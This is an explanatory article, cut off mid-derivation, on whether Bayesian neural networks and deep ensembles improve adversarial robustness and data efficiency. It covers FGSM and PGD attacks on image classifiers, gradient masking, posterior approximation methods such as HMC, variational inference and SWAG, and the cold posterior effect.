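# Bayesian neural networks and ensembles as a route to adversarial robustness and data-efficient learning

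## What are adversarial inputs, and what does it mean to average over many networks?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Most of the research on this subject uses image classifiers, which take the brightness of every pixel in a picture and return a probability for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them until the network gives high probability to the correct classes for a set of example pictures. This produces one setting of the parameters, but many other settings would have fitted the same examples about as well and can give different predictions for a new picture.

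A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of a single value for each, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from that distribution. A deep ensemble is simpler. It averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Researchers have proposed both methods as remedies for two weaknesses of ordinary networks, which need many labelled examples and fail on images that someone has altered slightly to fool them.

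### Adversarial inputs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) revealed the failure on altered pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a label they had chosen. The changes were almost invisible, but AlexNet classified every altered picture in the paper's printed sample as an ostrich.

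Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and accuracy was still 51%. Deliberate changes about sixteen times weaker reduced accuracy to 0%. The researchers called the deliberately altered images "adversarial examples", which are also known as "adversarial inputs".

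To state the idea exactly, write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. (The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.) The attacker looks for the worst input in the neighbourhood of $x$:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

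The expression $\|x' - x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any one pixel, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most the attacker may change any pixel. If the network gives $x_{\text{adv}}$ a wrong label, $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an adversarial input. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

The budget depends on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8 of the 256 brightness levels, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Experiments on MNIST's handwritten digits allow as much as 0.3, because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper and people can still read the digit after the change. Above 0.5, no classifier could tell the pictures apart, since the attacker could turn them all into the same uniform grey.

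### How an attacker finds them

The maximisation usually can't be solved exactly, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget, so attackers use the gradient to find an approximate solution. In training, the gradient gives the direction to move each parameter to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, to find how to change each one to raise the loss.

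The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The attacker runs the picture through the network, computes the loss against the correct label, and works backwards to find the slope of the loss, which is how the loss changes with each pixel's brightness. In a single step, the attacker then brightens every pixel with a positive slope by $\varepsilon$ and darkens every pixel with a negative slope by $\varepsilon$, however steep the slope is.

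Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such a crude method works because networks behave in a largely linear way. In a linear model, each pixel contributes its value times a weight, and the contributions add up. If there are $n$ pixels and the average size of a weight is $m$, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the shift is about 20 if every weight has size 0.1 and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the total by only about 0.7, which is why noise has much less effect than a deliberate change.

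For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM solves the maximisation exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network trained on the full MNIST task misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

A deep network is only roughly linear, though, and the slope at the original picture may point the wrong way a short distance off. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), described FGSM as "designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal". Projected gradient descent (PGD) spends more computation and corrects its course as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Its update is

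$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ stands for pulling the result back inside the budget. In order:

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
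4. Where a pixel has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, set it back to the limit.
5. Go back to the second step for a fixed number of rounds, then, if time allows, begin again from another random point.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took steps of 2 brightness levels and limited each pixel's total change to 8. Seven such steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the search often reaches the limit and continues along it. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, so the researchers conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The conjecture is still unproven, and it assumes that the gradients are informative, but some defences make them uninformative.

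### Measuring resistance

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. It depends on the attack and its budget as well as the model. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial inputs to make it resist attack, then tested it at a budget of 0.3. Its robust accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 starting points. The network and budget stayed the same, so the drop came from a better search for adversarial inputs. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the share of inputs that are safe from all attacks within the budget. Evaluators can tighten the limit by running several attacks and counting an input as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every one. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test set, robust accuracy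 is 50% under either attack alone but 0% when both are counted.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters. This definition needs refining for networks that make random choices at prediction time, as BNNs do when they sample parameters. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) specify that the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not the particular draw. Against a BNN, the white-box attacker therefore knows how the defender samples networks and can sample others in the same way.

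A black-box attacker cannot see the model's parameters, but can query the model and learn from its answers, or build adversarial inputs against their own network and hope that they also fool the target. Such inputs often do transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found that some of them fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. But transferred inputs can be much less effective than an attack with full access, so they are a weak test of a defence when used alone. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. Seven-step PGD with full access cut its accuracy to 50.0%. When the same attack was used to build inputs against an independently trained copy, the original network's accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had ordinary training, it was 86.0%.

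An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence after every detail of that defence has been fixed. Athalye and colleagues consider attempting one a necessary part of proposing any defence, and by 2020 nearly all proposals included an attempt. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack that beat an older defence, without working out what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues needed only known tools, but no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, and they concluded that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks.

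The most common trap is gradient masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes this as the local gradient direction failing to "usefully align" with the direction of the nearest adversarial inputs. FGSM and PGD then search in the wrong direction and miss those inputs, so the model looks robust. One cause can be pictured as a staircase, which rises overall but has zero slope at almost every point.

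One defence of 2018, thermometer encoding, worked much like this. It replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, so that a tiny change in brightness either did nothing or flipped a digit. Its inventors combined it with training on adversarial inputs and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 under their own white-box attack. Adversarial inputs borrowed from a different network lowered accuracy to 67%. A sound white-box attack should be at least as effective as a borrowed one, because an attacker who knows more can do everything that an attacker who knows less can do. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step-like encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients, left the defence itself unchanged, and lowered accuracy to 30%.

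"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists other symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random guessing within the budget finds adversarial inputs that gradient-based attacks missed, or an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures. Seven of the nine defences in the study relied on masked gradients. Randomness can also mask gradients, because the gradient of one random draw is a poor guide to the average over all draws. Attackers respond by averaging the gradient over many draws at each step.

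### Averaging over parameter settings

Suppose a defender wants to use many parameter settings in place of one. Bayes' rule says how much each should count. It combines two ingredients. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a probability for each setting before anyone has looked at the data; the usual prior for a neural network is a bell curve around zero for every parameter. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Their product, scaled so that the total is one, is the posterior:

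$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(D \mid \theta')\, p(\theta')\, d\theta'}$$

In a toy case, there are only two settings, A and B, with equal prior probability, and three training pictures. Setting A gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, and setting B gives each 0.4. The likelihoods are $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and $0.4^3 = 0.064$, a ratio of eight to one, so the posterior is 8/9 for A and 1/9 for B. For a new picture, A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.45. The Bayesian prediction weights each answer by the posterior, giving $\frac{8}{9} \times 0.9 + \frac{1}{9} \times 0.45 = 0.85$. With ten more training pictures of the same sort, the odds on A would be 8,192 to one, and B would barely affect the prediction.

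For a real network the sum over settings becomes an integral, the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s)$$

A tutorial by RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, describes the integral as an infinitely large ensemble in which each network is weighted by its posterior probability. In practice, people compute the right-hand side instead, drawing $S$ networks from the posterior and averaging their predictions. This average needs no explicit weights because networks with a higher posterior probability are drawn more often. Nobody can compute a deep network's posterior exactly, so the draws come from approximations that differ greatly in quality and in how much computation they need. A deep ensemble takes the same average over separately trained networks, although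 statisticians disagree about whether this approximates the Bayesian answer or is a different way of combining networks.

An adversarial input for such a model has to fool the average, which can be defined in more than one way. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) defines the worst input as the one that maximises the average of the networks' losses. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) recommends maximising the loss of the averaged prediction, and notes that averaging the networks' separate gradients usually gives a weaker attack.

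An example with two networks shows the difference between raising the average loss and lowering the averaged prediction. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, so the averaged prediction is 0.5. Lowering the second network's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average loss from 3.3 to 5.0 (using base-2 logarithms) but only lowers the averaged prediction to 0.4955. Lowering the first network's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 adds less than 0.1 to the average loss but lowers the averaged prediction to 0.455. An attacker who tries to raise the average loss therefore spends much of the effort on networks that are already wrong.

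### Two kinds of uncertainty

An average prediction of 0.5 from the same two networks could mean that the picture is ambiguous, or that the networks disagree about a picture that each finds clear. The first kind of uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. Disagreement between the networks indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which parameter setting is right. It normally shrinks as training examples accumulate and the posterior narrows, as it did for settings A and B.

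Entropy puts numbers on both. The entropy of a prediction, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when two classes have half each. The standard split, which Depeweg and colleagues worked out for BNNs in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), is

$$\underbrace{H\!\left[\tfrac{1}{S}\textstyle\sum_s p(y \mid x, \theta_s)\right]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{S}\textstyle\sum_s H\!\left[p(y \mid x, \theta_s)\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

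Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of their individual predictions, which measures how unsure each network is on its own. The difference between the two is the mutual information between label and parameters, $I(y;\theta)$. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we learned the right parameters.

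If two networks classify an input into one of two classes, and one gives the first class a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.01, each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits.

| Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
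| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.745 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The top two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total uncertainty, but knowing the right network would remove almost all the uncertainty in one and none in the other. In the third row, the networks disagree about whether the picture is ambiguous at all. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on jointly calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, singles out this mixture. All these figures depend only on the networks in the sample. Two networks that both gave the correct class 0.01 would have the same entries as the bottom row, because the formula measures disagreement and doesn't take into account which class is correct.

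### The two claims

One claim is that averaging reduces the amount of training data needed. When examples are few, many parameter settings fit them, and ordinary training in effect picks one. A BNN keeps them all, weighted by their posterior probability, so it can "account for many different explanations of the data", as RBC Borealis puts it. According to this argument, the average should predict better than a single network trained on the same small dataset. A related argument is that if epistemic uncertainty marks the inputs on which more data would help, people can label those first and skip the rest. This is called active learning, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists it among the standard uses of the entropy split.

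The other claim is that averaging protects against attack. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that under certain idealised conditions the gradients of the sampled networks cancel, so the average gives an attacker no direction to follow even when each network alone is easy to fool. Smith and Gal's *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) starts from the hypothesis that adversarial inputs lie away from natural images, in regions where the training data do not constrain the model. Sampled networks should disagree there, so a defender could detect adversarial inputs by their high epistemic uncertainty even if the model mislabelled them. By 2014 some researchers already suspected that too little model averaging partly explained why adversarial inputs exist, though Goodfellow and colleagues disputed this. Feng and colleagues, who set out to test the claim for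 BNNs, cite several later papers that start from this "inherent adversarial robustness".

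## How are the many parameter settings obtained?

The denominator of Bayes' rule makes a deep network's posterior impossible to compute exactly, because it sums the likelihood times the prior over every possible parameter setting. With settings A and B, that sum had two terms. A network with only 100 parameters, each restricted to ten values, would need $10^{100}$ terms, and modern networks have millions of parameters. For some simple models, such as linear regression, algebra gives a formula for the answer, but RBC Borealis notes that no such formula exists for a deep network.

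The numerator is much easier to compute. One pass through the training data gives the likelihood of a particular setting, and the prior is a short formula. Dividing one setting's numerator by another's gives how many times more probable the first is, because the unknown denominator cancels. These ratios are enough to draw samples from the posterior or to fit a simpler distribution to it. The methods that need the least computation use what ordinary training already produces.

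### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and its cheaper relatives

A sampling method moves between parameter settings so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm does this by proposing a random nearby setting. If the proposal is at least as probable as the current setting, the algorithm moves there. If it is only a fifth as probable, the algorithm moves with a probability of one in five and otherwise stays where it is. With millions of parameters, almost any sizeable random move leads to a much less probable setting, so the algorithm explores very slowly.

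Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to reach distant settings that are still probable. It treats the parameters as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is

$$U(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) - \log p(\theta)$$

Low ground corresponds to high posterior probability. Each draw takes three operations:

1. Give the ball a push of random strength and direction.
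2. Follow its path in many small steps, computing the slope of $U$ over the whole training set at each one.
3. Compare the ball's total energy (height plus motion) at the two ends of the path. A perfect simulation would conserve it. If the energy has risen, reject the new setting with a probability that grows with the rise, and keep the old one.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, showed how much computation this takes. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier with about 270,000 parameters. Each draw took 70,248 steps, each requiring a full pass through 40,960 CIFAR-10 pictures. They ran three separate sequences of draws, called chains, and discarded the first 50 draws of each. Obtaining the 720 draws they kept took more than 60 million passes through the data, compared with a few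 hundred for ordinary training.

HMC's samples approach the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, but nobody can be sure how long that is. Izmailov and colleagues checked whether pooling the chains gave more varied results than a single chain. Pooling made little difference to 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but a large difference to some individual parameters, so the chains had explored different regions that gave similar predictions. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found sampling workable for deep networks across several datasets, but warns that a chain can look settled and still change over exponentially longer timescales.

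Another family of samplers reduces computation by estimating the slope from a minibatch, a small random selection of training examples. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise of a calibrated size to ordinary training steps, so that the parameters keep moving instead of settling. SGHMC is a variant with momentum. Both usually skip the accept-or-reject test, which would need the full dataset, so errors from the minibatches and the finite step size distort the samples. *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) reduces this distortion by going through the minibatches in one order and then in reverse. It proves that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size, but the proof assumes a landscape with a single bowl, which a neural network doesn't have.

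### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user chooses a simple family of distributions $q(\theta)$ and adjusts its settings to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\left[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\right]}_{\text{fit to the data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\left(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)\right)}_{\text{distance from the prior}}$$

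The first term is the average training loss of networks drawn from $q$. Minimising it alone would concentrate $q$ on the best-fitting settings. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the prior and keeps $q$ broad where the data don't determine the parameters precisely. Minimising the sum is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from $q$ to the true posterior, because the two differ only by $\log p(D)$, the logarithm of the troublesome denominator, which is the same for every $q$.

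Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015, gives each parameter its own independent bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each parameter adds $\frac{1}{2}(\sigma^2 + m^2 - 1) - \ln\sigma$ to the second term. This amount is 0 when the parameter's curve matches the prior and rises to 1.8 when the curve narrows to $\sigma = 0.1$ with $m = 0$, so training narrows the curve that far only if the fit improves by more than 1.8. At each training step, the algorithm draws a random number $e$ from a standard bell curve for every parameter, sets $\theta = m + \sigma e$, computes the loss on a minibatch, and uses the gradient to update $m$ and $\sigma$.

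This doubles the number of values to learn, and the random draws make the gradient noisier, but it still takes far less computation than HMC. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) measured about a hundredfold difference in operations on networks with three layers of 50 units, in runs too short to reach full predictive quality. The resulting posterior is cruder than HMC's because independent bell curves cannot represent parameters that vary together, or several separate regions of good settings. The KL divergence also heavily penalises a $q$ that puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so $q$ tends to settle inside one region and have too little spread.

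Defining the prior over parameters causes a further problem. In a network with the common ReLU units, doubling the weights and bias going into a layer and halving the weights coming out leaves every prediction unchanged. As RBC Borealis points out, a bell-curve prior still gives the two versions different probabilities. Function-space variational inference avoids this by changing the second term to compare, on a set of inputs, the outputs of networks drawn from $q$ with the outputs expected under a prior over functions. The user can then express a belief about predictions directly, for example that they should be uncertain far from the training data. Each training step needs extra passes through the network for these inputs, and the result depends on which inputs the user picks, because the comparison ignores all others.

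### Methods built on ordinary training

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Normally all units are back on when the network makes predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, continues the random switching during prediction. The user runs each picture through the network perhaps 50 times and averages the answers. Training requires no extra computation. But the developer's choice of dropout rate largely determines how much the sampled networks differ. At a fixed rate, the switching also doesn't fade as examples accumulate, whereas a true posterior narrows. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) notes that Monte Carlo dropout has a variational interpretation but doesn't directly optimise the variational objective.

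The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network with parameters $\theta^*$, at the bottom of a valley in $U$. It measures the curvature there and fits a bell curve to match:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\left(\theta^*, H^{-1}\right), \qquad H = \nabla^2_\theta\, U(\theta^*)$$

For a single parameter, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. With many parameters, $H$ is a table with an entry for every pair, so a network of 11 million parameters needs more than 100 trillion entries. Practical versions therefore build $H$ from much smaller tables. The approximation depends entirely on the shape of the valley at one point. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) links the approximation's difficulties with deep networks to the assumption of a bell curve, and *From Global to Local* (2025) argues that the real posterior is highly degenerate,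 meaning that the parameters can change in many directions without affecting its density.

Stochastic weight averaging with a Gaussian (SWAG) gathers information from a wider area. After the usual training, the user keeps the learning rate fairly high so that the parameters move around the valley instead of converging. SWAG records these settings, computes their mean and a compressed summary of how they vary together, and draws new networks from a bell curve with that mean and variation. This takes little more computation than a longer training run, but it still describes only one valley, and the spread of the sampled networks depends partly on the chosen learning rate.

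Deep ensembles, by contrast, train several networks from different random starts. Training ten networks finds up to ten separate valleys but gives no information about the width of any of them. The ensemble weights every network equally, whatever its posterior probability, and takes ten times as much computation as one network in both training and prediction. A hybrid called MultiSWAG runs SWAG from several random starts to capture variation both between valleys and within each one.

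### How close do the cheap methods come?

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples as a reference to measure how far methods that need less computation were from the posterior, using two measures on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Agreement is the share of pictures for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over pictures, so 0 means identical probabilities.

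| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| SGHMC with a cyclical step size | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, independent bell curves | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

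The top row is the practical upper limit, since even HMC chains don't agree perfectly with each other. The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, although only variational inference is Bayesian by design. The image comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace or SWAG.

Being close to the posterior did not always make a method more accurate. When the researchers damaged the test images with noise and 15 other kinds of corruption, HMC's average accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ensemble and 78.8% for SGLD.

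These results bear on an old dispute about whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. Izmailov and colleagues argue that an ensemble represents the Bayesian average more faithfully than some methods that everyone accepts as Bayesian. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, a paper that advocates sampling, reply that ensembles are a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. These positions are compatible, because adding networks to an ensemble brings it closer to the average over everything that training might produce, and that average need not equal the posterior predictive. The two were fairly close on CIFAR-10, though, and this measured distance is more useful for predicting what an ensemble will do than whether the ensemble counts as Bayesian.

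### The cold posterior effect

A closer approximation is only worth paying for if the posterior itself predicts well. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it often didn't. They sampled from an altered posterior,

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\left(-U(\theta)/T\right)$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable settings. In the toy case, cooling to $T = 1/2$ changes the odds on A from eight to one to 64 to one, as if every training picture had appeared twice.

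At $T = 1$, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 predicted worse than a single network with ordinary training. Temperatures below 1/10 improved it greatly, and even at 0.0001 the sampled networks together beat the single one. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had been using temperatures below 1 for years, often by giving the second term of the variational objective a weight far below 1, and that one team had done so because of a programming mistake.

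The sampler seemed to work correctly, because it matched HMC on small networks with artificial data, where $T = 1$ worked best. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior, because networks drawn from it tended to assign the same few classes to every picture, but changing the prior's width did not remove the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the effect to data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training pictures to add variety. The network trains on many versions of each picture, but the likelihood counts only one, so the posterior at $T = 1$ is too spread out. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmentation cannot explain the result on film reviews, which didn't use it. Izmailov and colleagues found $T = 1$ best there too, but they used HMC and a narrower prior, and either could account for the difference.

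Another explanation is how datasets are curated. Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, noted that curators often keep a picture only if several labellers agree on it. Each label then carries the evidence of several but is counted as one, and cooling roughly corrects this. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) tested this with pictures that about 50 people had labelled. Giving the likelihood more weight weakened the effect, but the weight required did not match the number of labellers, so curation cannot be the whole explanation. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argued that standard priors imply much noisier labels than CIFAR-10 has, and that cooling compensates for this.

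In all these accounts, the posterior at $T = 1$ gives the training labels too little weight. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally, in work that forms a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits the data.

Researchers still disagree about whether cooling is legitimate. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, defend it as a reasonable response to knowing that the model is imperfect. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) objects that it targets something other than the true posterior. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) points out that at a temperature of zero the posterior becomes a deep ensemble, which blurs the distinction between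 BNNs and ensembles. A published result for "a BNN" may therefore describe a much narrower distribution than Bayes' rule prescribes, so it is worth checking the temperature before treating the result as evidence about the posterior.

### How large a network can each method handle?

Full HMC is still used only for research on networks of roughly ResNet-20's size, but minibatch samplers have been run on much larger ones. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) introduced pSMILE, a sampler that starts from already trained networks. It undoes any step with an unusually large energy error instead of using the usual accept-or-reject test. This takes little compute but leaves some bias. They ran it on image classifiers with 11.2 million and 22 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, the smaller classifier reached 91.4% accuracy with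 pSMILE, compared with 90.0% for a deep ensemble. An older sampler with a cyclical step size also reached 91.4%, so the gain over the ensemble did not depend on the new algorithm.

Sommer and Rügamer, who develop sampling methods themselves, list a sampled image classifier with 73 million parameters and a language model in which the sampler covered 218 million of 8 billion parameters. They report that sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, when it once took 10 or 100 times longer. Prediction is the harder problem, because every sampled network must process every input, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as using one network. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence at these sizes.

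Of these methods, variational inference has been used to train the largest networks from scratch. Shen and colleagues' optimiser, IVON, learns a mean and a standard deviation for every parameter with nearly the same amount of computation as Adam, the standard optimiser. They trained a 773-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 and obtained slightly better predictions than with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, a network with 25.6 million parameters reached 77.5% accuracy when they averaged its predictions over 64 samples of the parameters. Using only the means gave 77.3%, and AdamW gave 75.2%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the way IVON trains, although averaging also made the network's confidence match its accuracy more closely. HMC requires far too much computation to provide a reference for networks this large, so these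 results show that IVON is useful but not how close it comes to the posterior.

The Laplace approximation has been used for comparison on the 11.2-million-parameter classifier, and the size of network it can handle depends on how coarsely the user summarises the curvature. Monte Carlo dropout works with any network trained with dropout. SWAG needs storage for several extra copies of the parameters, and a deep ensemble needs enough compute to train the same network several times.

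## Does averaging over parameter settings let a network learn from fewer examples?

A Bayesian neural network could need fewer examples than an ordinary one for three reasons. Its prior may contain information that the examples lack. The marginal likelihood, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule, penalises needless complexity, so it can help a developer choose a model that suits a small dataset. Averaging may also improve predictions by cancelling the errors of individual networks. A single network can benefit from the first two, so only an improvement from averaging itself supports the claim that many parameter settings are better than one.

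### A model with one weight

A model with a single weight $w$ shows what a prior contributes. Each training example is $w$ plus random noise with variance 1. Without a prior, the estimate is the average of the $n$ examples, and its expected squared error is $1/n$.

The Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, here a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule then gives another bell curve as the posterior, with mean

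$$\hat{w} = \frac{y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_n}{n + 1}$$

The plain average would come out the same if there were one extra measurement with the value 0. The pull towards 0 makes the estimate less sensitive to noise but also biases it. For a particular true weight, the expected squared error is

$$\underbrace{\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{w^2}{(n+1)^2}}_{\text{bias}}$$

If the true weight really does come from the prior, $w^2$ is 1 on average and the total is $1/(n+1)$.

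| Examples | Plain estimate's error | Bayesian estimate's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |

The prior counts as exactly one example in every row of the table, so it affects the result a lot with two examples and hardly at all with a hundred.

A narrower prior reduces error more if it is right. With a variance of 0.01, it counts as 100 extra measurements of 0, and the expected error with two real examples is $1/102$, or about 0.01. But if the true weight is 2, far outside the range that this prior makes plausible, the Bayesian error with two examples is 3.85, against 0.50 for the plain estimate. With 100 examples it is still 1.00, a hundred times the plain estimate's error, and with 10,000 examples it is about five times as large.

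Averaging does not cause these gains and losses. The model predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, so averaging its predictions over the posterior gives $\hat{w}x$, the same prediction as a single model with weight $\hat{w}$. Ordinary training can find that weight using weight decay, a penalty on large weights that has the same effect as a bell-curve prior. The rest of the posterior only shows how uncertain the estimate is.

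### The penalty on complexity

In the one-weight example, someone had to choose the prior's variance. The marginal likelihood offers a way to choose it from the training data. For a model $M$, which includes its prior, it is

$$p(D \mid M) = \int p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid M)\, d\theta$$

This is the probability that the model gave to the training labels before any training, averaged over the prior. A flexible model can produce many different datasets, so it has less probability to give to each one. In the one-weight model with prior variance $v$, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, compared with a model that fixes $w$ at 0, splits into two parts:

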